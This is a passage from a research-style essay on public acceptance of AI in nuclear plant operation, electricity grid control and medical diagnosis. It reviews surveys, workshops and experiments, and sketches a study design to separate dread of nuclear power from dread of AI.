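ADANES, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented in Shanghai in July 2026, is harder to classify. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes a five-layer AI system for the whole life of a reactor, but ADANES stands for Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, which is a type of reactor. In this design, a particle beam supplies neutrons to a core that can't sustain a chain reaction alone, so switching off the beam stops the reaction. The claim that ADANES "fundamentally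 changes the safety logic" of conventional reactors could therefore refer to the accelerator as much as to the AI. Until the plan is clearer, ADANES is poor evidence that China will soon let a learned model run a power station.

People in the industry disagree about how much of a plant's operation AI will take over. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects humans to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time, IT之家 reports. But Rian Bahran, a US Department of Energy scientist, showed a slide at an IAEA symposium estimating that future AI-controlled plants would need less than five per cent "human intervention during normal operations". 404 Media quotes a critic who called the claims on his slides "quite concerning". A neighbour who accepts NIVA because humans still run the plant has not thereby accepted the level of automation Bahran describes.

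### What the staff think

Rapid adoption shows that utilities are willing to buy AI, but it is little evidence of what the people who have to work with it think. In ANS's *AI at work*, managers at Southern Nuclear, which operates reactors, describe their own AI agents enthusiastically, but managers are usually enthusiastic when explaining a programme they chose. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Lauderdale, who is selling AI tools, says that the industry can't meet its goals without AI because it is short of engineers, and that the tools should help workers, "not ever replace them". His promise suggests that he expects workers to worry about their jobs.

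Researchers quoted in ANS's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) support AI that informs operators. One of them, Zhao, said the industry would not let AI "take control" of reactors. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) addresses the factors that make people and AI work well together in a plant. But there is no good public evidence on how many operators trust these systems, or whether they trust them to the right degree.

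That last point matters because an operator can accept AI too readily. If every engineer in a survey praised NIVA, the result would look like success, even if half of them had stopped opening the documents behind its answers. Usage records would be more informative because they could show how often staff check a source, and whether they reject the tool's suggestions more often when the suggestions are wrong.

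### Three ways the dreads could combine

The missing public survey is easier to plan with the possible results written down. Let *R* be the average perceived risk of a plant. Let *N* be 1 for a nuclear plant and 0 for a gas plant, and let *A* be 1 if AI controls its output and 0 if staff do. Then

*R* = *a* + *bN* + *cA* + *dNA*

Here *a* is the perceived risk of a gas plant run by staff, *b* is what "nuclear" adds to that risk, and *c* is what AI adds in a gas plant. AI adds *c* + *d* in a nuclear plant, so *d* is the difference between the perceived risk AI adds there and what it adds in a gas plant. The following figures are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

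| Hypothesis | Gas, staff | Gas, AI | Nuclear, staff | Nuclear, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dreads add up | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Nuclear dread swamps AI dread | 30 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| AI dread swamps nuclear dread | 30 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| AI is a safety aid | 30 | 25 | 60 | 45 |

If dread of AI simply adds to dread of nuclear power, AI raises perceived risk by the same 15 points in either plant, and *d* is zero. The German public prefers human control as the main aim of AI governance, which gives some reason to expect at least this much. AI could also raise perceived risk more in the nuclear plant, putting *d* above zero, if people fear losing control most where a mistake could be catastrophic.

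Dread of nuclear power can swamp dread of AI, or the reverse. Americans in 2013 rated nuclear power the least controllable of 30 hazards, and someone who already sees a reactor that way may not care whether a person or an AI moves the control rods. Alternatively, AI control could alarm people so much that the kind of plant hardly matters to them.

The third possibility is that AI makes a reactor seem safer. Operators made the accident at Three Mile Island worse, so it is reasonable to want a machine that notices what tired people miss. A weak analogy comes from Quinnipiac University's April 2025 poll, in which 53 per cent were comfortable with AI helping police identify suspects but only 27 per cent with AI screening loan applications. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor, suggested that people see the police use as protecting society. The wording may also explain the difference, since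 AI would "assist" somebody in the police question but "screen" applications in the loan question.

On this evidence, AI that gives advice or monitors for faults has a fair chance of being accepted as a safety aid, while AI that controls a reactor's power probably adds to public dread. Both are guesses from analogy, and an experiment could prove either wrong.

### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could randomly assign each participant one short description of a power plant, varying the type of plant, the AI's task and the operator's role. The plant would be a gas plant, a large reactor or a small modular reactor. The AI would search documents, adjust the plant's output or order an emergency shutdown. If the AI adjusts output or orders shutdowns, an operator would approve every action, monitor the AI and be able to stop it, or have no role.

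Adjusting output and ordering a shutdown are both ways of controlling a reactor, but a shutdown system exists only to prevent harm. If people object to an AI that adjusts output but welcome one that orders shutdowns, they are objecting to what the AI is used for. If they object equally to both, but less when an operator approves each action, they are objecting to the loss of human control.

Each plant also needs a comparison version with no AI. It should mention the ordinary automatic controls that such plants already have, because otherwise participants might compare AI with a plant run entirely by hand. Adding this version makes eight versions of each plant and 24 in all.

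All participants would then rate the plant's risk and answer the classic questions about dread, control and familiarity. They should also answer separate questions about whether they would support the plant and whether they would object to it at a public hearing. Giving them the chance to send a real comment to the regulator would show whether they were prepared to act on their answers.

The choice of scale could decide the result. If people rate an ordinary reactor's risk at 6.5 out of 7, AI can't add more than half a point, and the researchers would mistake the scale's limit for swamping. The 1978 survey's scale avoids this because it had no upper limit. But if AI raised the perceived risk of a gas plant from 30 to 45 and that of a reactor from 60 to 90, the reactor's increase would be twice as large in points, although both risks would have grown by half. The researchers would have to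 decide in advance whether "adding up" means equal differences or equal ratios. The safety-aid hypothesis is easier to test because it predicts a fall in perceived risk, which would show on either scale.

Sample size is the main expense. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 390 people per version, or 780 in total, for the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions. Estimates of *d* are noisier because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting a *d* of 5 points takes about 780 people in each of four versions, or roughly 3,100 in total. Putting 780 people in every version would take nearly 19,000. A cheaper study could concentrate on large reactors and gas plants, with AI adjusting the output under one form of oversight, and put smaller groups in the other versions.

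Half of the participants should also see the same accident figures whatever the plant or the AI's role, as in the 2019 experiment. If they believe the figures and AI still worries them, the reason can't simply be that they expect more accidents. The other half should see no figures, because people living near a reactor can't yet look up how often AI-controlled reactors fail.

The study should include people who live near reactors as well as a national sample. In a 2022 Bisconti survey of people within ten miles of a plant, 86 per cent would have accepted a small modular reactor at the site, against 70 per cent of the general public in the 2026 survey. People near plants may be less worried about AI too, or they may want to protect a workforce that includes their neighbours. They are also the most likely to attend a hearing.

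## Do people accept AI in running the electricity grid?

Researchers have asked household customers what they think of AI in electricity, but have hardly asked people about AI in nuclear plants. The answers on electricity are mostly favourable, though they mainly concern things customers deal with themselves, such as bills and thermostats. There is much less evidence on what customers think of AI in the grid's control room.

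### What customers can see

AI can forecast how much electricity people will use and how much the wind and sun will supply. It can also find equipment that is about to fail, run household devices such as car chargers when power is cheap, and help operators balance supply with demand. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) reports that the number of balancing instructions from Britain's national control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000.

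Customers can see what happens to their own thermostat or car charger, but they would probably notice forecasting, fault-finding and balancing only if the power failed.

Most AI in control rooms still supports human decisions. Lucy Yu, the British government's "AI Champion" for clean energy, reports in *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) that companies already use AI to help operate, maintain and plan the grid, but that autonomous grid operation is not yet mature or common anywhere in the world. AI that acts without human approval may therefore be further along in home car charging, where software can decide when to charge, than in control rooms.

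### Ofgem's workshops

The best direct evidence comes from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. For its *Understanding consumer attitudes on AI use in the energy sector* (2024), the research company Thinks Insight and Strategy held three two-hour workshops in June 2024, in Watford, in Wrexham and online for Scotland. Each had 12 household customers, split into two groups by age and confidence with technology. Participants first answered questions at home, then discussed 12 scenarios for AI in the energy sector, some already in use.

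| Use of AI | Reaction | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Answering enquiries and comparing tariffs | Accepted | A human for harder questions |
| Handling complaints and requests for financial help | Mostly resisted | A human who understands the problem |
| Classifying customers as vulnerable | Wary | Protection against mistakes |
| Giving advice based on smart meter data | Younger people accepted it, older people were reluctant | Clear savings |
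| Writing emails and personal energy plans | Accepted | Human checks and an opt-out |
| Managing the network | Accepted | Human oversight at every stage |
| Adjusting appliances as prices change | Accepted | An override and an opt-out |
| Auditing a home's energy use | Accepted | Privacy and an opt-out |

People resisted AI most in conversations, where the worst outcome is usually distress or a wrong bill, and accepted it in the network, where a failure could cut off a whole region. We would expect the opposite if catastrophic potential determined their answers. When the researchers ranked the six factors that participants used to judge the scenarios, benefits to the customer came first and the level of risk came fourth.

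The participants saw a loss of supply as the most serious danger, and one said that for some people it was "literally life or death". Another said of the smart grid, "If this all works then it's great. If it doesn't? Then it's catastrophic." But they had no view on whether AI made a failure more or less likely. They mostly assumed that a regulated industry had the expertise to use AI safely, and they expected a more efficient network to lower their bills.

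The wording of the scenario probably made participants more accepting. They were told that the AI was designed to make the grid more reliable, efficient and sustainable and that it "could manage the network", but not how it could fail or whether a person would approve its actions. They asked for human oversight at every stage, so their acceptance is much stronger evidence of support for advisory AI than for the autonomous operation that Yu expects to develop.

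Ofgem describes the findings as indicative only, and the study, by design, produced no percentages. Only two of the 36 participants were over 70 and only six had low confidence with technology, so the differences between older and younger people are based on very few participants. The workshops show what reasons people give after someone explains grid AI to them, but not how common those reasons are.

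### Who controls the thermostat

Larger surveys have covered AI in the home. The Smart Energy Consumer Collaborative, an American non-profit organisation, surveyed 1,530 people in June 2024 and found that 61 per cent expected AI to be valuable for their household electricity use. Among people who had used AI systems such as ChatGPT, the figure was 76 per cent.

The Collaborative promotes the benefits of smart energy as well as studying consumers, and only its members can see the full results. Some of the published results are unfavourable, though. Utility Dive reports that only 12 per cent of respondents thought AI systems were very accurate, and that 73 per cent were concerned about data privacy. The most popular service was advance notice of power cuts and maintenance, which interested 69 per cent. Only about half were interested in letting AI control their devices to optimise their electricity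 use.

A newer and much larger survey found the same reluctance to give up control. EY's *How can AI amplify energy wellbeing in an era of competing priorities?* (2026) covers 17,200 consumers in 20 markets, including Britain and the United States. Sixty-one per cent already used AI for energy-related tasks, such as managing smart devices. But when people imagined living in a fully equipped smart home, only 34 per cent would hand over control of the heating and cooling, 21 per cent the battery and 19 per cent the car charger. Twenty-two per cent would not enrol any device in an automated programme, even if it saved them money.

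EY advises energy companies, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems they could pay to solve. It also asked people about giving control to an energy provider, whatever software the provider used, so those who refused may distrust the company more than the AI. In Britain, Ipsos' *Britons are cautiously open to sharing energy data* found that 52 per cent of people did not trust energy companies to give them the best deal.

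An experiment suggests that explanations can reduce this resistance. Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023), in *Don't touch that dial*, asked 500 Americans to imagine a smart thermostat from their utility. Participants gave the range of temperatures they liked in winter, then read a message about a new setting, which for some was two degrees below that range. The message used either mild or commanding language, and half the participants also saw the current outdoor temperature, humidity and wind speed.

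Commanding language and unwelcome temperatures made people feel that the thermostat threatened their freedom. When the new setting was outside their preferred range, people who saw the weather information were more willing to accept it. It is surprising that a line of weather data mattered so much, since it hardly explains why a house should be colder. However, the thermostat was imaginary, so nobody experienced the temperatures.

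### The smart meter precedent

Utilities have already faced public opposition to one digital technology in the home, the smart meter, which records electricity use at short intervals and sends the readings to the utility automatically. When American utilities installed millions of these meters around 2010, some residents feared that the radio signals would harm their health, the readings would expose their private lives and the meters would overcharge them.

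Wannie Park, whose company manages energy for data centres, recalled residents telling council meetings that smart meters would spy on them or cause cancer. He attributed the opposition to "a lack of education" (Gioino, *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*, 2026), but that explains only some of it.

Little evidence supported the health fears. In 2011 the California Council on Science and Technology, which advises the state, concluded that smart meters exposed people to much less radio energy than mobile phones or microwave ovens do. The complaints about bills were also mostly mistaken. Consultants working for California's utility regulator tested Pacific Gas and Electric's meters in 2010 and found them accurate. They attributed the high bills largely to hot weather and price rises, but criticised how the company had treated customers who complained.

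The privacy fears were more reasonable, because frequent meter readings can reveal when people are at home or asleep. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search under the US Constitution when its utility collected readings every 15 minutes. The court allowed the practice because it found the search reasonable.

Opt-outs did more than education to settle the dispute over smart meters. From 2012, Pacific Gas and Electric customers could keep an old-style meter for $75 up front and $10 a month, with lower charges for poorer households. Few did, and some objectors resented paying to avoid a device they had never asked for. But anyone frightened or angry enough could refuse a smart meter without having to stop the whole programme.

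In Britain, where households can refuse a smart meter, some older participants in Ofgem's research still suspected suppliers of pushing the meters for their own profit, so they rejected AI advice based on the readings. An unpopular device can evidently make people suspicious of the AI that a company later adds to it.

An opt-out would not work for AI in a control room, because every household shares the same network. Participants in Ofgem's research recognised this, and although they insisted on opt-outs for AI in the home, they did not expect one for the network.

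### Opposition to data centres

Americans have objected much more strongly to the data centres that AI needs than to AI on the grid. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent of 1,000 adults surveyed in March 2026 opposed building an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent for a local nuclear plant. Forty-eight per cent were strongly opposed to a data centre and 34 per cent to a nuclear plant. The questions had nearly the same wording, but the nuclear question mentioned the benefit of electricity for the country, while the data centre question mentioned support for AI technology. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much more people value electricity.

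Voters acted on these views on 3 November 2026, when they favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

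Votes are better evidence of behaviour than polls, but the places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Campaigners tend to force a vote where opposition is already strong, and many of the measures were in Ohio. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding.

### Is it dread?

The reasons people give are mostly about money, resources and nuisance. When Gallup asked opponents to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Sixteen per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

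In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 72 per cent cited electricity costs and 64 per cent water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). The same complaints came up in Gallup's poll, but at far lower rates, probably because people agree with more reasons when a pollster suggests them than they think of on their own.

Small sums of money also change people's answers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent supported a new data centre in their area, but only 23 per cent did if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill. People whose support depends on $5 a month probably don't fear a catastrophe.

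One of the measures that voters approved doesn't single out AI. Bonatesta reports that voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over 500,000 gallons of water daily, so a large enough factory would also need their approval.

The difference between men's and women's responses also suggests that people object to data centres and nuclear plants for different reasons. In the full Gallup results, 67 per cent of women and 38 per cent of men opposed a local nuclear plant, a gap of 29 points. For data centres, the gap was only 8 points, with 76 per cent of women and 68 per cent of men opposed. Surveys have long found that women see more risk in nuclear power than men do. If the same kind of fear were behind opposition to data centres, we would expect a wider gap there.

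Researchers don't appear to have asked the classic dread questions about data centres, so all of this evidence is indirect. People may also not state all their reasons. A resident who dislikes AI might talk about water because it sounds more persuasive at a council meeting. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found that 68 per cent of people who considered AI innovative favoured data centres, making them one of the few groups in favour. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, close to 80 per cent of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five factors on a list that included AI development.

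Dislike of AI therefore probably adds to the opposition to data centers, but it doesn't easily explain why that opposition grew so fast. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that the 12-point rise in four months was concentrated in views of the data centers themselves, while the share of people wanting more regulation of AI did not change. Most of the opposition looks like a dispute over who pays for a data center and who decides whether it is built. The wish for local control overlaps with one part of dread, but the opposition lacks the fear of mass death that is also part of dread.

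### Could it spread to AI on the grid?

Rising bills are the most likely reason for people to turn against AI in the grid. Ofgem's participants accepted it partly because they assumed it would save them money, and they gave their views in 2024, before data centres became a major election issue. JD Power's *Utilities Outlook 2026* reports that more American customers now blame AI for high electricity costs. Those customers may not believe a utility that tells them AI will cut their bills.

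There is little sign yet that concern about data centres makes people less willing to accept AI in running the grid. In EY's survey, 23 per cent of consumers blamed data centres for rising energy costs, far fewer than blamed general inflation (69 per cent) or energy companies' profits (48 per cent), and many of them were using AI to manage their energy anyway. But no survey seems to have tested the link directly by asking the same people about both data centres and AI in the control room. The UK government commissioned Yu's review of AI in electricity networks to cover public trust, but not where data centres go or how much energy they use. Although that separation is reasonable for engineers, customers may not make it, because they receive a single bill.

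### If the lights went out

Grid AI may have met little resistance because hardly anyone notices it. Most of Ofgem's participants found it vague and remote from daily life, even after the researchers had described it. Some, mainly older people, preferred not to hear about every use of AI because it would only worry them. Participants thought the best compromise was a web page for anyone who wanted to know more. This lack of resistance is tolerance at most, and people who have never heard of grid AI can't be said to tolerate it.

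A major blackout blamed on AI could quickly change public attitudes, though this is an inference, because nobody appears to have blamed one on AI so far. Ordinary software contributed to a blackout in August 2003, when an alarm system failed in an Ohio utility's control room and the operators did not realise that they were losing power lines. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Investigators also blamed overgrown trees and poor training, and the public did not turn against control-room software.

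People would probably be less forgiving of AI, since most Americans already think it is developing too fast. They may also settle on a cause long before engineers do. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, speculation about hackers and renewable energy began within hours, while the technical investigation took months. If a utility admitted amid such speculation that it had been using AI without its customers' knowledge, the blackout could become a signal event even if the AI had worked correctly. Attackers' growing ability to use AI would make the rumours harder to dismiss.

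The public's reaction to a blackout would also depend on what the AI had done. If a dispatcher had acted on its bad forecast, people could blame the dispatcher, the company or the software. If the AI had switched off the lines itself, it would be the obvious thing to blame, and people would probably press regulators and politicians to require human approval for every action. A rule written soon after the blackout might also restrict the forecasting tools that help to prevent blackouts.

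## Why do patients want a human beside medical AI?

Most Americans want a human to help read their medical scans even if AI would do it better. In its March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading scans. Eighty-one per cent would still prefer to rely on both, 14 per cent on a human alone and 3 per cent on AI alone.

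Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, thinks the answers reflect a lack of trust in AI. But someone who trusts AI could also give the most popular answer, because respondents weren't told that AI alone was better than the two together. Suppose AI misses 10 tumours in every 100 and a radiologist misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated and a flag from either is enough to call the patient back, together they miss only 2 in 100, but raise more false alarms. If the radiologist has the final say and sometimes overrules the AI when it is right, the pair can do worse than the AI alone.

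This reasoning doesn't apply to the 14 per cent who wanted only a human, because they turned down what the pollsters had described as the better reader. Twenty per cent of people with household incomes below $50,000 wanted only a human, compared with 8 to 10 per cent in the higher income groups. Poorer people may expect to get AI in place of a doctor rather than alongside one, but the pollsters didn't ask for reasons.

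### Uniqueness neglect

The best-known explanation comes from Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They offered about 200 business students a free stress assessment, telling some that a doctor would make the diagnosis and others that a computer with the same record of accuracy would. Forty per cent of the first group signed up, compared with just over a quarter of the second. In another experiment, people would pay more to switch from an AI provider to a similar human one than to switch from the human to the AI.

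A later experiment measured how much the type of provider mattered compared with accuracy and cost. Participants repeatedly chose between three providers, each human or automated, 81, 84 or 87 per cent accurate, and priced at $20, $40 or $60. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a provider's appeal. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) restate the averages in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* as −29.8 for being automated, 26.5 for accuracy and −2.2 for cost. They interpret these figures as showing that the type of provider mattered most, with accuracy a close second.

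That ranking depends on the options offered. The best provider was only six percentage points more accurate than the worst, and a wider gap would probably have made accuracy matter more. People also varied widely in how they felt about automation, with a standard deviation of 52.2 in that score. If the scores followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the automated provider.

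Longoni and colleagues attribute the resistance to uniqueness neglect, the concern that AI is less able than a human to account for a person's unique characteristics and circumstances. A woman with an unusual combination of symptoms, for example, may think that software trained on thousands of other patients will treat her as an average one. The researchers found that people who saw themselves as more unique were more resistant, and that uniqueness neglect statistically accounted for the resistance.

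They also found that the resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. The second result is especially informative because someone who thought AI was simply bad at medicine should have objected to it for other people too, unless she cared much less about their health than her own.

The concern is sometimes justified. A program may take in more details about a patient than a hurried doctor does, but it can do badly with kinds of patients that are rare in its training data.

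### How much accuracy makes up for

The psychologists Pezzo and Beckstead objected in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020) that the 2019 paper had overlooked an important result in its data. In three of the 2019 paper's experiments, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either human or AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. These were the average answers when the second provider was an AI with the better record.

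| Medical task | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Assessing a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4, so people preferred the AI when it was better. Accuracy also had a much larger effect than the type of provider. With the other factors in the experiment set aside, accuracy explained 45 to 48 per cent of the remaining variation in answers, and the type of provider explained 13 to 22 per cent.

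Longoni and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people favour a superior AI less strongly than they favour an equally superior human, not that people always reject AI. Both sides are right about the data, and their findings together suggest that patients value human care but will give it up for a good enough machine. Quinnipiac's respondents didn't have to give it up, because they could choose the more accurate AI and keep the human as well.

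### The doctor as a black box

People often complain that AI is a black box whose reasoning they can't follow. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge argue that patients don't understand doctors' reasoning either, but think they do. Their evidence comes from five experiments with 2,699 people.

In one experiment, people rated their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm checks a mole for cancer. They then had to explain the process and rate their understanding again. Their ratings fell in both cases, but more for the doctor, so they had overestimated their understanding of the doctor more than of the algorithm. In later experiments, a short explanation of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it.

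Patients seem to value an explanation even when it means less accuracy. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked patients to choose between an accurate AI whose decisions they could follow and a more accurate one whose decisions they couldn't. Seventy per cent chose the first. If Cadario and colleagues are right, these patients hold AI to a standard that their doctors don't meet. But a patient who can't follow her doctor's reasoning can still ask him questions and complain if he was careless, so she has other reasons to trust him.

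### The same advice under different labels

A patient may prefer a doctor's advice simply because they think it is better. To rule this out, researchers show everyone the same text and change only the named source.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group believed that a doctor had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had written them together. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them.

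In the first experiment, people rated answers labelled as a doctor's 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than those labelled as AI's, and 0.27 more empathetic. These are small effects. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the doctor label would give the higher reliability rating about 58 per cent of the time. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, which used a sample representative of the UK. People in that experiment were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had been involved.

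The label did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand. A general dislike of AI, of the kind the affect heuristic describes, should have lowered that rating too, so people seem to have doubted particular things about AI, including whether it could care about a patient.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found a similar preference among 1,502 Americans. On a credibility scale from 1 to 5, advice from a human nurse averaged 3.53, compared with 3.21 for the same advice from ChatGPT and 3.13 from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. The difference between the two AI sources was not statistically significant, so describing the AI as a specialist didn't help. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46, while accurate advice that went against it scored 3.12.

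People may well prefer what an AI writes when they don't know the source. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people rated AI responses as more trustworthy than doctors', even when the AI was wrong. In a Duke University survey of 1,455 people, also covered by Digital Health Insights, participants mildly preferred messages written by AI but were more satisfied if they thought a human had written them. Patients don't seem to notice a machine-like style, so that is not why they want a human involved.

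### What the human has to do

The label experiments appear to contradict the Quinnipiac poll. Most people in the poll wanted AI and a human together, but Reis and colleagues found that advice from a doctor and an AI did no better than advice from an AI alone. That result is also hard to reconcile with Longoni and colleagues' finding that resistance disappears when the AI only supports a doctor.

The difference may lie in who was in charge. Reis and colleagues told the third group that the answers came from a chatbot and that a doctor had revised and supplemented them. In the earlier experiment, the doctor made the decision with the AI's support. Patients may regard a doctor who makes the decision as their own doctor, but not one who only edits a chatbot's answers.

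This can't be the whole explanation, because people can think less of a doctor for using AI at all. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated their willingness to make an appointment with a doctor based on a description. The average was 3.61 when the description didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration, and about 3.15 when the doctor used it for diagnosis or treatment. Even administrative use made people less willing, and the ratings for the three uses did not differ significantly from each other.

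The study method may also affect people's answers. Pollsters show all the options to people, who can then compare them and see that a doctor with AI has more information than a doctor alone. In a label experiment, each person sees only one version, so the mention of AI may seem like a warning.

In another experiment, which Wadley reports in *The algorithm will see you now*, 3,000 American adults each judged 12 imaginary medical visits, shown in pairs, in which AI made a diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, the complaint was a rash. People were 18.4 per cent more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, and up to 32.5 per cent more likely if the AI performed at or above the level of specialists. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration also made them more likely to choose a visit. Because every visit involved AI, the study can't show how many people would have avoided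 AI altogether, but it suggests that patients value a large gain in accuracy more than a clinician's presence.

Nicholson Price, a law professor who worked on the study, warned that clinicians won't always have the time or skill to check an AI's work on each patient. If he is right, putting a clinician in the room could satisfy patients without making them any safer.

### Patients in 43 countries

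Busch and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest international survey of patients' views on medical AI. Between February and November 2023, 13,806 patients filled in questionnaires at 74 hospitals, about half of them in radiology departments. Overall, 58 per cent had a positive view of AI in medicine and 10 per cent a negative one.

One question asked how they would want a diagnosis made if AI and doctors were about equally accurate.

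| Who makes the diagnosis | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| Both together, and doctors decide | 72.9% |
| Both together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both together, and AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

The answers resemble those in Quinnipiac's American poll, although these patients came from many countries and were not asked to imagine that AI was better. Most also wanted the human to make the final decision, a point Quinnipiac's question did not settle. Support for AI alone was higher in the Global South (7.7 per cent) than in the Global North (2.6 per cent), perhaps because doctors are scarcer in the South.

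Patients were most positive about AI as a second opinion for doctors (68 per cent), then AI that analyses X-rays (59 per cent) and AI that diagnoses cancer (55 per cent). More than 60 per cent worried that AI would reduce their contact with doctors, and a similar share worried that it would replace doctors. Fewer (53 per cent) worried about data protection.

A larger share, 71 per cent, said they would prefer a clinic or practice that used AI. Busch and colleagues suggest that patients may see AI as a sign of a modern hospital. A simpler explanation is that this question had no neutral option. When asked for their general view, a third of patients chose the neutral answer.

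The hospitals surveyed whoever was willing to take part, so the results don't represent all patients. Views also varied a good deal between hospitals.

### Serious illness

Patients in the survey were less willing to accept AI for more serious illnesses. Eighty-nine per cent would accept it for minor illnesses such as a cold, 61 per cent for something like appendicitis, and 34 per cent for severe conditions such as cancer. The last figure seems inconsistent with the 55 per cent who were positive about AI diagnosing cancer, but the two questions differed. The one about diagnosing cancer specified "certified" software. The one about severity didn't specify the AI's role, so some patients may have imagined it treating them.

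Experiments have not found the same pattern. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, gave 2,675 people a story about either leukaemia or sleep apnoea, a much less deadly condition. According to Busch and colleagues, the severity of the disease made no significant difference to whether people chose AI. HealthITAnalytics reports that 53 per cent chose a human and 47 per cent AI, and that participants were more likely to accept AI if their own doctor supported it. Landrum and colleagues found that people's preference for a human nurse was no greater for advice about chest pain than for advice about eating eggs.

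The survey and the experiments may disagree because the survey put all the levels of severity into one question, while people in the experiments judged one case at a time. Seeing the levels together invites people to draw a line somewhere, and many may feel they ought to be more careful about cancer than about a cold.

Patients who were ill were also much more negative about medical AI. Among those in very poor health, 56 per cent had a negative view, compared with 7 per cent of those in very good health. The first group had only about 200 patients, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error. Busch and colleagues point out that depression or bad experiences of care could explain it, in which case these patients may distrust medicine in general. The gap is still a reason not to rely on polls of healthy people, who can treat the question as hypothetical.

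### The Swedish mammography trial

All these studies measure people's opinions of medical AI, not its effects on patients. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides unusually good evidence of those effects. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

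Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Interim results had shown that it reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. The uncertainty matters because a more sensitive test can find slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone. A clear fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that the extra tumours were dangerous.

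Radiologists were involved throughout, so the trial tested roughly what 81 per cent of Americans say they want. Because it did not test AI alone, it can't show whether the human reader was still necessary. For most women, though, AI replaced the second radiologist. Someone who tells a pollster she wants "a combination of both" may not realise that this can mean fewer human readers than she has now.

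### Is it dread?

Dread seems a poor description of most of this reluctance, partly because dread includes a fear of catastrophe. A reactor accident could threaten a whole region, including people who never used the reactor's electricity, whereas a misread scan harms one patient, who had the scan hoping to benefit from it. X-rays also scored close to average on dread in the 2013 hazard survey.

The experiments also suggest that fear of a fatal mistake is not the main cause. People did not prefer the human nurse more strongly for chest pain than for eggs, and they did not object to AI treating other people. They doubted AI's empathy and its attention to them as individuals, neither of which is on the classic dread scales.

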